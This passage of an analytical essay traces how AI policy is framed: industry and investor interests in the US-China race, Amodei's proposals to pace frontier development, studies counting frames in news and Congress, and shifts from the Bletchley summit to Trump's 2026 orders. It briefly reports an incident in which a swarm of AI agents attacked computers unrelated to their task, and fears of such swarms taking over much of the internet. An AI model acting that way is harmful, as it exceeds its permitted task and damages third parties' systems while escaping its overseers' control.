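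Defence suppliers had more to gain directly. The heads of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. General-purpose developers now sell to the Pentagon too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received a Pentagon award in 2025 with a ceiling of $200 million.

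The race frame has supported opposite policies under two presidents. Under Biden, one group of advisers and funders worried that China might reach AGI first, and officials restricted exports of advanced chips. Under Trump, a different group with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel has favoured deregulation and selling American technology widely. Kratsios, who signed the 2025 AI plan, was a managing director at Scale AI.

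A company's position on chip exports often matches its commercial interests. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic doesn't sell chips but competes with Chinese models, and it has supported stronger controls, as Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported in 2025. Both companies could be sincere, but commercial interests probably influence how companies analyse Chinese power.

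Investors have used the argument too. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay called for a vast expansion of computing and energy to stay ahead of China. He soon started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He was investing on the basis of his own forecast, which is some evidence that he believed it.

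According to Responsible Statecraft, Andreessen says that policymakers in Washington favour regulating AI until he mentions China, and then want American companies to win. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against concentrated power in the technology industry, says companies also use competition with China as an argument against antitrust cases and privacy rules and for public funding.

This doesn't prove that the talk produced the contracts or the policies. The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI, and a company that works for it may know more than most about Chinese weapons. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, gives more of the responsibility to state actors and policy pundits, who see AI as vital to national security. The two accounts are compatible, because officials who fear China want technology that companies want to sell them. People also move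 between government and these companies.

### OpenAI before and after

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he feared the AI industry could do significant harm to the world. He proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, with safety standards and independent audits. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) reports that participants in the wider series of hearings that followed overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

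Less than two years later, OpenAI sent the Trump administration its proposals for the AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, the submission mentions China more than 30 times, at least once in every policy proposal. The company cited the contest with China as a reason to build data centres faster, to use more AI in government and to let developers train on copyrighted work. Abiri quotes Altman telling another Senate hearing in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

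In 2023 OpenAI had a clear lead, and a licence would probably have been harder for smaller competitors to get. By 2025 it had strong rivals, needed enormous amounts of electricity and faced a growing number of state bills. It was also addressing a president who had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office.

But the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to the best American ones, so an honest analyst might also have worried more about China in 2025. OpenAI had also made the argument before. Altman told the senators in 2023 that American leadership in AI was critical. The New Yorker reported that as early as 2017 he told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed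 its emphasis and the remedy it proposed more than its beliefs, as one would expect of a company that chooses its frame to suit its audience.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei uses the catastrophic-risk and race frames together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers must make models more capable at a slower pace, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because, in that summer's incident at OpenAI, a swarm of agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

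His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement could be legally difficult, so this step needs government support.
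3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He now believes one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He therefore wants to keep export controls on chips while the United States negotiates with China.

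The two frames fit together much as Aschenbrenner suggested, because a comfortable lead leaves time for safety work and export controls help preserve that lead. The controls also make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept the plan, because the people offering to cooperate want China to have fewer chips. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

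President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" within days of the first essay, but Altman and Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic. The company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a common speed limit could preserve its lead. Karpf also notes that Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay the share sale.

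Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them with supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are backed by a government that can impose fines. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator earns as much as they do, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic.

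Anthropic's commitments address some of this. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, although no law requires it to. The November essay also proposes legislation, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. So Karpf is wrong to suggest that Amodei simply wants the industry to regulate itself. A speed limit would not obviously favour the leader either, since companies that are behind could use the time to catch up.

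The objection about independence is stronger. A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Such commitments would be more convincing if evaluators could publish their findings without the company's permission and someone else paid them.

In a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November, signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Their main charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the decision in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers counted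 over 1,000 signatures within a week.

People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. A safety researcher may want it to stop building frontier models, while an accelerationist may only want it to stop frightening people. Amodei defends the company by arguing that a leading developer can get others to adopt safer practices, because job applicants and customers reward them. He concedes that such a company also speeds up the whole field. The real dispute is whether the first effect outweighs the second, and showing that Anthropic is sincere would not settle it.

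### Promoters with no AI to sell

Advocacy groups compete for grants, publicity and influence, even though they don't sell AI. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a foundation that is a major funder of work on catastrophic risk. It supported RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two think tanks whose staff and ideas influenced Biden's chip controls. Money meant to prevent a catastrophe thus helped to fund work behind a policy that supporters of the race frame also wanted. The foundation also supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. It is also the main funder of the publication Transformer, as Transformer's article about the foundation's influence discloses.

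Rights groups have wealthy backers of their own. In 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. But a stake in a frame need not be financial. In *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observe that many leaders of the campaign against biased AI are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, and that they often know unfair treatment from experience. Their interest in the outcome is also part of why they noticed the problem.

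Unions use whichever frame helps protect their members' work. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring writers to use AI. A year later the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, supported SB 1047, even though the bill was about catastrophic risks and would have done little for actors directly. Churches have less at stake financially. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life persuaded Microsoft and IBM to sign its Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, which gave the academy a hearing in the industry and the companies a respectable endorsement.

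### How AI became partisan

For several years neither American party had a settled position on AI, so advocates could win support from both. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) identifies four things that can make a new issue partisan: competing definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tool, which groups take part, and which part of government handles it. The paper draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and a study of four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

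Legislators could at first avoid conflict through what the study calls "subsystem shopping". A subsystem is the set of committees, agencies and interest groups that deals with one kind of policy. For example, the sponsor of a bill on chatbots might present it as child protection, which both parties support, rather than as civil rights or business regulation, on which they already disagree. Deferring to non-partisan experts also helped.

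This became harder as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party, lobbyists coordinated better, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Companies have more reason to organise against a duty to prevent discrimination, which creates costs for them, than against a commission that only studies AI.

The survey reached fewer than 2 percent of the country's state legislators, and the case studies cover only laws that passed. Bills that failed may have been more partisan from the start. Campaign Legal Center finds that AI industry donors support sympathetic candidates of either party.

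### Why an interest does not refute a frame

Knowing who profits from an argument doesn't settle whether it is true. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026), Chris Hyams, a former head of the jobs site Indeed, calls the claim that slowing down would hand victory to China a "self-serving con" and points out that the loudest supporters of speed have money in AI. But Hyams sits on the board of a super PAC that campaigns for AI safeguards, so an opponent could dismiss him in the same way. His better argument is that Chinese companies learn so much from American models that they would probably slow down if American companies did.

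What someone stands to gain or lose by saying something affects how much weight to give their word. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that an AI system is dangerous. If its maker would warn about it 90 percent of the time whether or not it was dangerous, perhaps because warnings attract investors, the warning should leave your estimate at 20 percent. Now suppose an employee resigns and gives up valuable shares to issue the same warning. If employees do this 30 percent of the time when a system is dangerous and 5 percent of the time when it isn't, your estimate should rise to 60 percent.

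By this standard, the letter that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026 deserves some weight. The Institute for Progress reports that they asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if progress slowed, so their signatures suggest that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

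Critics of the industry face suspicions about their allies. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that users in China had apparently used its models for covert campaigns to influence the American debate about AI. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) connects these campaigns with the fight over data centres. OpenAI wants more data centres, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with China, but the campaigns may still have been real. If a resident objects that a data centre will raise electricity bills, anyone can check that claim against the bills, even if a fake account in China posted it first.

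## Which frame led between 2016 and 2022, and how do we know?

Researchers have counted how often journalists, politicians and the public used each frame, but they disagree about which was most common. Competition led in one large search of American news, and innovation led in tweets from the public. In tweets from members of Congress, innovation and ethics were almost level. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how researchers count.

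### How to count a frame

The easiest method is a keyword dictionary. A researcher lists words that signal a frame, and a computer marks every text that contains one. This works on millions of texts, and anyone can repeat the search, but the search doesn't capture what the writer meant. Take the sentence "AI could change how the Army keeps soldiers safe". In a dictionary written for tweets from Congress, "change" signals innovation, "Army" signals competition and "safe" signals ethics, so this bland sentence would count towards all three frames. A dictionary also misses ideas expressed in words that aren't on its list.

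People who read the texts can judge meaning. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) describes rules for finding the competition frame by hand. "China is outpacing other countries" in a technology counts because one side gains on another, while a company "under fire" does not because the phrase describes only one actor. A commercial annotation firm applied the rules to about 19,000 documents. Two people coded a tenth of the documents independently and agreed on 97 percent of these. That is good, but less impressive than it sounds, because only about 7 percent of the AI articles contained the frame, and two coders who each picked 7 percent at random would agree 87 percent of the time. On single paragraphs, where the frame was about as rare, the coders agreed 87 percent of the time, which may be no better than chance.

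A program can also learn from hand-coded examples to label new texts, though it learns the coders' mistakes too. Ghosh and Loustaunau's best classifier caught 87 percent of the real cases, but about a quarter of what it flagged was wrong.

Newer studies use a language model to interpret each text. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to sum up the moral of each of thousands of news stories in a few keywords. Human raters found 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. Yet the two models' lists of the ten most common keywords differed considerably, scoring 0.32 on a measure of overlap where 1 means identical rankings.

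With a topic model, researchers don't have to choose the frames in advance. The model groups words that tend to occur together, and the researchers then decide what each group means. The groups may be subjects rather than frames. For example, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which used a topic model on news and Twitter, reports that news had relatively more about components such as smart-home devices, and Twitter more about issues such as European law. "Smart-home devices" names no problem, cause or remedy, so it is hardly a frame in Entman's sense.

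### Competition in American news

The best-known counts come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its first study, *Mainframes* (2020), covered more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles describing AI as a competition kept growing, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world, while a growing share used it to call for change or criticised the frame itself. An article arguing that there is no AI arms race could therefore still add to the count.

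In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI, and 3,207 of those used at least one of four frames.

| Frame | AI as | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 | Peak share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 2015 |
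| **World without work** | A replacement for human labour | 688 | 301 | 2015 |
| **Economic gold rush** | A source of enormous wealth | 670 | 337 | 2018 |
| **Killer robots** | Weapons that choose their own targets | 480 | 96 | 2015 |

The competition frame led, with almost as many articles in 2020 as the other three frames combined. The killer robots frame nearly matched it in 2015 but later fell to last place. Imbrie and colleagues note that the 2015 peak in killer robots coverage coincided with a burst of activity by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They also suggest that foreign policy writers adopted the competition frame first and general audiences picked it up from them.

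Competition's lead is weaker evidence about rivalry between the United States and China than it seems, because the category also includes rivalry between companies. The search looked for words such as "battle" or "competition" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. Three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 509 of the 1,702 competition articles, and many of those 509 were presumably company self-promotion. In the New York Times, killer robots came first with 121 articles, compared with 105 for competition and only seven for the gold rush.

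More than 95 percent of the AI articles used none of the four frames, so most news about AI did not present it as an arms race, a jobs crisis or a bonanza, at least not in the words searched for. But many of these articles were not neutral. When Imbrie and colleagues read 250 of them, they found advertisements, passing mentions of AI and frames they had not set out to count.

They also found six articles in 250 that the search should have caught. The same rate across all the remaining articles would mean about 2,900 missed, nearly as many as the search found. Ghosh and Loustaunau give another reason to suspect a large undercount. Their hand coders found the competition frame in 6.5 percent of AI articles from the same news database (649 of 9,984), while the keyword search found it in 1.4 percent. The samples differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap that wide. The ranking could still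 be right if the search missed all four frames about equally often, but nobody has checked this.

Imbrie and colleagues left the ethics-and-rights frame out of their comparison, so it could not have come out ahead. They mention bias and surveillance only as "proto-frames" for others to study. Catastrophic risk had no category of its own either. The study counted an article that mentioned AI and "existential risk" under killer robots, even if the article had nothing to do with weapons.

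### Ethics in Congress

The political scientist Daniel Schiff did include an ethics frame in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). He used keyword dictionaries to compare three groups of texts from 2017 to 2019: public tweets with the hashtag #AI, tweets about AI by members of Congress, and New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. The innovation frame covers growth and new technology, the ethics frame social harms and values, and the competition frame geopolitical rivalry. A text could contain several frames or none.

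| | Public tweets | Congress tweets | New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of texts** | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 5,773 |
| **Innovation** | 19% | 28% | 90% |
| **Ethics** | 5% | 28% | 68% |
| **Competition** | 4% | 13% | 69% |

The totals for Congress don't show how much its framing changed. Ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI tweets in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, overtaking innovation. Competition rose from almost none to about a quarter. Among the public, ethics grew only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent.

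Over the whole three years, the dictionary counted 417 congressional tweets about innovation and 413 about ethics, but that order is doubtful. Schiff checked 1,000 congressional tweets by hand and found that the dictionary caught 93 percent of those about innovation but only 87 percent of those about ethics. Correcting for the tweets it missed and those it wrongly counted would put ethics ahead, by roughly 465 to 417.

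But "ethics" is a very broad category here. Its dictionary includes "safe", "threat", "fear" and "unemployment", and the search for AI tweets also picked up self-driving cars, facial recognition and deepfakes. A senator who wanted safer self-driving cars would therefore count as discussing AI ethics, as would one who feared that AI threatened humanity. The rise shows that members of Congress talked more about what could go wrong, which is not quite the same as adopting the ethics-and-rights frame.

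AI was also a very minor topic in Congress. Members sent about 1.1 million tweets in these years. Roughly one in 740 was about AI, and fewer than half of the members who tweeted ever mentioned it. With so few tweets about AI, a single hearing or an enthusiastic member could noticeably change the weekly figures.

### Did Congress follow the public?

Schiff also tested whether members of Congress tweeted more about AI when the public did. In weeks when public tweets about AI were one standard deviation higher, Congress sent about 1.5 more AI tweets than its average of 6.7, an increase of 22.4 percent. The reverse link was much weaker, at 2.4 percent.

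The link between the public and Congress was statistically significant only for the innovation frame, where the increase was 20.2 percent. The increase was 13.1 percent for ethics, which could fairly easily have arisen by chance, and 3.7 percent for competition, which is indistinguishable from zero. Schiff concludes that the public had no special influence on ethics, although governments, companies and campaigners had all said it should. Members of Congress may have listened only to what they wanted to hear, or the people tweeting may have cared more about innovation.

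Schiff did not detect public influence on ethics, but this does not show that there was none. Schiff allows that there may have been some influence, too small for the data to confirm. A rough calculation from Schiff's figures also suggests that the gap between ethics and innovation could be due to chance.

It is also unclear which group led the other. The 22.4 percent figure compares tweets from the same week, so a scandal or a product launch could have prompted both groups at once. When Schiff used only public tweets from one to three weeks earlier, the link weakened and was no longer significant. In a different model, which included the Times and data from earlier weeks, public tweets did explain about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. Schiff warns against reading the main results as proof of causation. The study's "public" is also limited to Twitter users,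 who tend to be younger, more educated and more often male than other Americans.

### Growth and good works in government documents

Government documents are longer and more deliberate than tweets, and researchers have mostly studied them by close reading. Ulnicane and colleagues had six people code their 49 European and American documents from 2016 to 2018. They left out ethics guidelines, which other scholars had already analysed, and documents about a single field such as health or jobs. These choices were reasonable, but they mean the collection cannot show how prominent ethics was while organisations were publishing dozens of sets of AI principles.

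Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges*, returned to the same documents to examine the purposes they set out for AI, and found two side by side. One was growth and competitiveness, as in a British report's forecast that AI would add £140 billion to the economy by 2034. The other was solving social problems such as disease and climate change. The European Commission combined them in a single document, warning that industry "cannot miss the train" and praising AI's help in treating chronic illness.

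Ulnicane expected controversy between the two aims but found none. The documents rarely discussed whether faster growth might conflict with the social goals. Many presented regulation as a possible burden on competitiveness, while the Commission presented it as one of Europe's strengths. A keyword count would have recorded both frames in such texts without showing that their writers saw no conflict between them.

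*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compared official strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany and found much the same argument in all four. The strategies described AI as an unstoppable revolution and said that leaders had to act because a country that fell behind would lose prosperity or security. Even Germany's high-tech strategy warned that "the fast beat the slow".

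But the four governments wanted very different things from AI. Germany emphasised manufacturing and self-determination, and France spoke of AI in the service of humanity. The Trump administration promised to remove barriers for American companies and workers. In its 2017 plan, China envisioned a more closely monitored and stable society. All four cited competition as the reason they had to act, but competition did not determine which policies they chose.

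Four powerful countries may also resemble each other more than other countries do. Guenduez and Mettler's *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) combined a topic model with close reading of AI policies from 33 countries and found six common narratives, whose prominence varied by country and over time. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster's *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (2022) also found considerable variation in how 22 countries and the EU planned to govern AI.

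### Why the counts disagree

Both of the large American counts include the New York Times, but their results differ widely. Imbrie and colleagues found the competition frame in 105 of the paper's AI articles, or roughly 3 percent, while Schiff found it in 69 percent. The counts cover different years, but they differ much more in how they define the frame. Imbrie and colleagues required a word for rivalry right beside a mention of AI. Schiff required only one word such as "China", "war" or "rank" anywhere in the article, which is more likely in a long article. Schiff checked the keyword dictionaries by hand on tweets but not on Times articles, so the percentages for the newspaper deserve the least trust.

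A frame's share also depends on which articles are counted in the total. In Imbrie and colleagues' search, competition appears in 53 percent of the articles that used any of the four frames, but in only 1.4 percent of those that mentioned AI. Many articles that mention AI are not mainly about it. When Piper and Pearman searched for the term in news from 2022 to 2024, they got 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. Only 8,924 remained after they filtered for articles with AI as a central topic. Discarding passing mentions can therefore make a frame's share several times larger, even if the coverage hasn't changed.

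The choice of categories can also change which frame leads. In Schiff's data on Congress, innovation and competition tweets combined comfortably outnumber ethics tweets, but when the two are counted separately, ethics is level or slightly ahead.

### What the counts support

Economic promise was probably the most common frame for AI in English-language public discussion, at least until 2020. By Schiff's count, it led among the public and in the Times. It also appears throughout the government documents. Piper and Pearman, summarizing earlier research, likewise report that news coverage before chatbots dealt far more with productivity and efficiency than with ethics or governance. Talk of rivalry was well established in national strategies and growing in Congress, but its share of AI news articles was no higher in 2020 than in 2015.

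Catastrophic risk was marginal in the American news that Imbrie and colleagues searched. The killer-robots category, which included articles mentioning existential risk, made up only 0.2 percent of AI articles in 2020. Even if that is a severe undercount, the frame was far from leading. None of these studies counted the development-and-equity frame. The documents Ulnicane read mention the UN's development goals, but mostly as problems that AI would help solve.

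The evidence is thinnest for 2021 and 2022. Schiff's data end in 2019 and the data from Imbrie and colleagues end in 2020, so neither dataset can show whether ethics kept its lead in Congress or competition overtook it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

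## Which frame has led since 2023?

Later studies do not show which frame has led since ChatGPT appeared, because Piper and Pearman sorted news stories by their moral rather than their frame, and Listokin read only congressional debates about state AI laws. The best evidence for the years since 2023 is what governments signed, repealed and renamed. These texts have exact dates, and diplomats argue over single words in them. But they record what leaders wanted to say in public, and a president can change a government's vocabulary in a week, as Donald Trump did in September 2026.

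On this evidence, the race frame has led in Washington since January 2025. No frame clearly led before then, although the fear of catastrophe reached heads of government in 2023.

### Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration along with the EU. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through misuse or because people could not control them. A non-profit had given the same warning in a one-sentence statement five months earlier.

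The governments accepted the catastrophic-risk frame's account of the problem but did not adopt its remedy of limits on developers. Sunak had said the week before that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". The declaration also covered bias, privacy and help for developing countries. MeriTalk, an American news site about government technology, describes it as focused heavily on safety and equitable access.

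Kamala Harris, the American vice president, argued for a wider definition of the danger in a speech in London on the first day of the summit. She described an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him. Harris was applying "existential", the strongest word in the catastrophic-risk frame, to the harms that concern rights campaigners.

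That week Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, which gave the frame a place in government. Neither institute could force companies to hand over models, so both depended on agreements with developers.

### Biden's order

President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. It drew on all four frames.

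| Frame | What Biden told agencies to do |
|---|---|
| **Catastrophic-risk** | Make developers report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests; tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| **Ethics-and-rights** | Give landlords, benefit offices and federal contractors guidance on avoiding discrimination |
| **Race** | Make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas; give American researchers more computing power |
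| **Development-and-equity** | Write a handbook on using AI in poorer countries |

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for mobilising industry, to require the reports. This was the closest he came to what securitisation theorists call an exceptional measure. But only the first of the order's eight guiding principles is about safety and security, and most of the others concern workers, consumers, civil rights, privacy and innovation.

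Biden's toughest AI policy came from the race frame. On 17 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, his administration tightened its 2022 export controls on advanced chips. Chinese companies now needed a licence to buy those chips, and would probably not get one. Biden's executive order on AI required American developers to report test results showing that a model was dangerous, but did not forbid them to release the model. If the leading frame is the one behind the strictest rules, the race frame was arguably ahead even in the year of Bletchley.

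The balance moved further toward innovation in 2024. At the second summit, in Seoul in May, governments made innovation and inclusion equal aims with safety. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, still promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. This was the strongest safety promise made at any of the summits, but nobody could enforce it. In October, Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security that told agencies to keep the United States ahead in developing safe AI and made the US AI Safety Institute the industry's main government contact for safety tests.

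Biden's officials also held one round of talks on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had done much to promote the race frame, had recommended seeking such a commitment three years earlier.

### Dominance

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, published by the Federal Register (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Its title refers to American leadership instead of safety, which was in the title of Biden's order.

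DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on the day of the repeal. R1 came close to the best American models on reasoning problems, and DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a comparison that Robert Work had made about AI in 2017. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry and said that cheaper methods could be a good thing.

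Others framed DeepSeek's R1 differently. Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's app within days because it was dissatisfied with DeepSeek's answers about personal data. For a university in Dakar, R1 was a powerful model that anyone could download for free. Even among those who agreed that there was a race, some took R1 as proof that the chip controls had failed and others as a reason to tighten them.

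The third summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The French hosts had already replaced "safety" in the title with "action" before Trump took office, so the change of tone was not entirely his doing. But his vice president, JD Vance, made it much sharper when he told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety".

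About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while a British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The British refusal is therefore not evidence of support for the race frame.

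### What the safety institutes lost

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments still seemed concerned about catastrophic risk, judging by what each institute would study.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
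| **New name** | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) |
| **Still studies** | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI-assisted crime | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| **Gives up or plays down** | Bias and freedom of speech | Anything that looks like regulation or censorship |
| **Takes on** | More work with defence and security agencies | Tests of rivals' models; resisting foreign rules on American companies |

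The ethics-and-rights frame lost the most influence. Officials can present a model that helps to make nerve gas as a threat to the nation, which fits the idea of a contest between nations, but it is harder to present a model that rejects black job applicants more often that way. In September 2025 the American centre published tests in which DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The tests may well have been sound, but a body that Biden's officials had set up to examine safety was now also reporting on which country was ahead.

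British officials kept more of the original purpose. They still study how people might lose control of AI, and their institute reported the incident with a Claude model in August 2026.

### Official language in Trump's orders

Trump's later orders repeat the same few words. His November 2025 order on using AI in science, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), declares that America "is in a race for global technology dominance". The December order against state AI laws, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by promising that leadership in AI will bring "dominance across many domains". The White House text of that order also calls Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

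By June 2026 Trump had changed one word in his framing, calling his next order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a measure for innovation and security. The order opens with the familiar claim that the United States leads because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), again refers to global dominance. But according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the order also called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before their release.

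Ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. This went much further than the order's language suggested. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Judged by wording alone, the race frame was as strong in June 2026 as a year before.

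### From "hoax" to accord in fifteen days

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the first of his essays on pacing AI development. Day (2026) reports in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised outside evaluators the same access to his company that Amodei had offered. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right."

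Trump rejected a slowdown in AI within days, telling reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he thought the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them. On 14 September he called the risks a "hoax". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), published the next day, adds that he considered efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

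This clearly rejected the catastrophic-risk frame, but it was also strange, because someone who believes rogue AI is a hoax has no need to be a guardrail against it. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observes that Trump had made the debate personal. That made his position easier to reverse, since he could later present any safeguard as his own achievement.

At the UN General Assembly that month, Trump proposed calling AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in letters, press statements, websites and reports. Existing rules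 and contracts could keep the old term. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, got 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress.

Trump's term "super intelligence" simply refers to AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) warned readers in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Until Congress accepts a new definition, the term means whatever American law already calls AI, which is far from what Nick Bostrom meant by superintelligence. The law's definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so it would probably include COMPAS, the risk score from Broward County.

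Renaming AI "Super Intelligence" creates a practical problem for people who want superintelligence banned, because in official US usage they now seem to be asking for a ban on all AI. It is unclear whether Trump intended this. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Trump's own explanation, that he disliked the word "artificial", is also believable.

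### The summit with Xi

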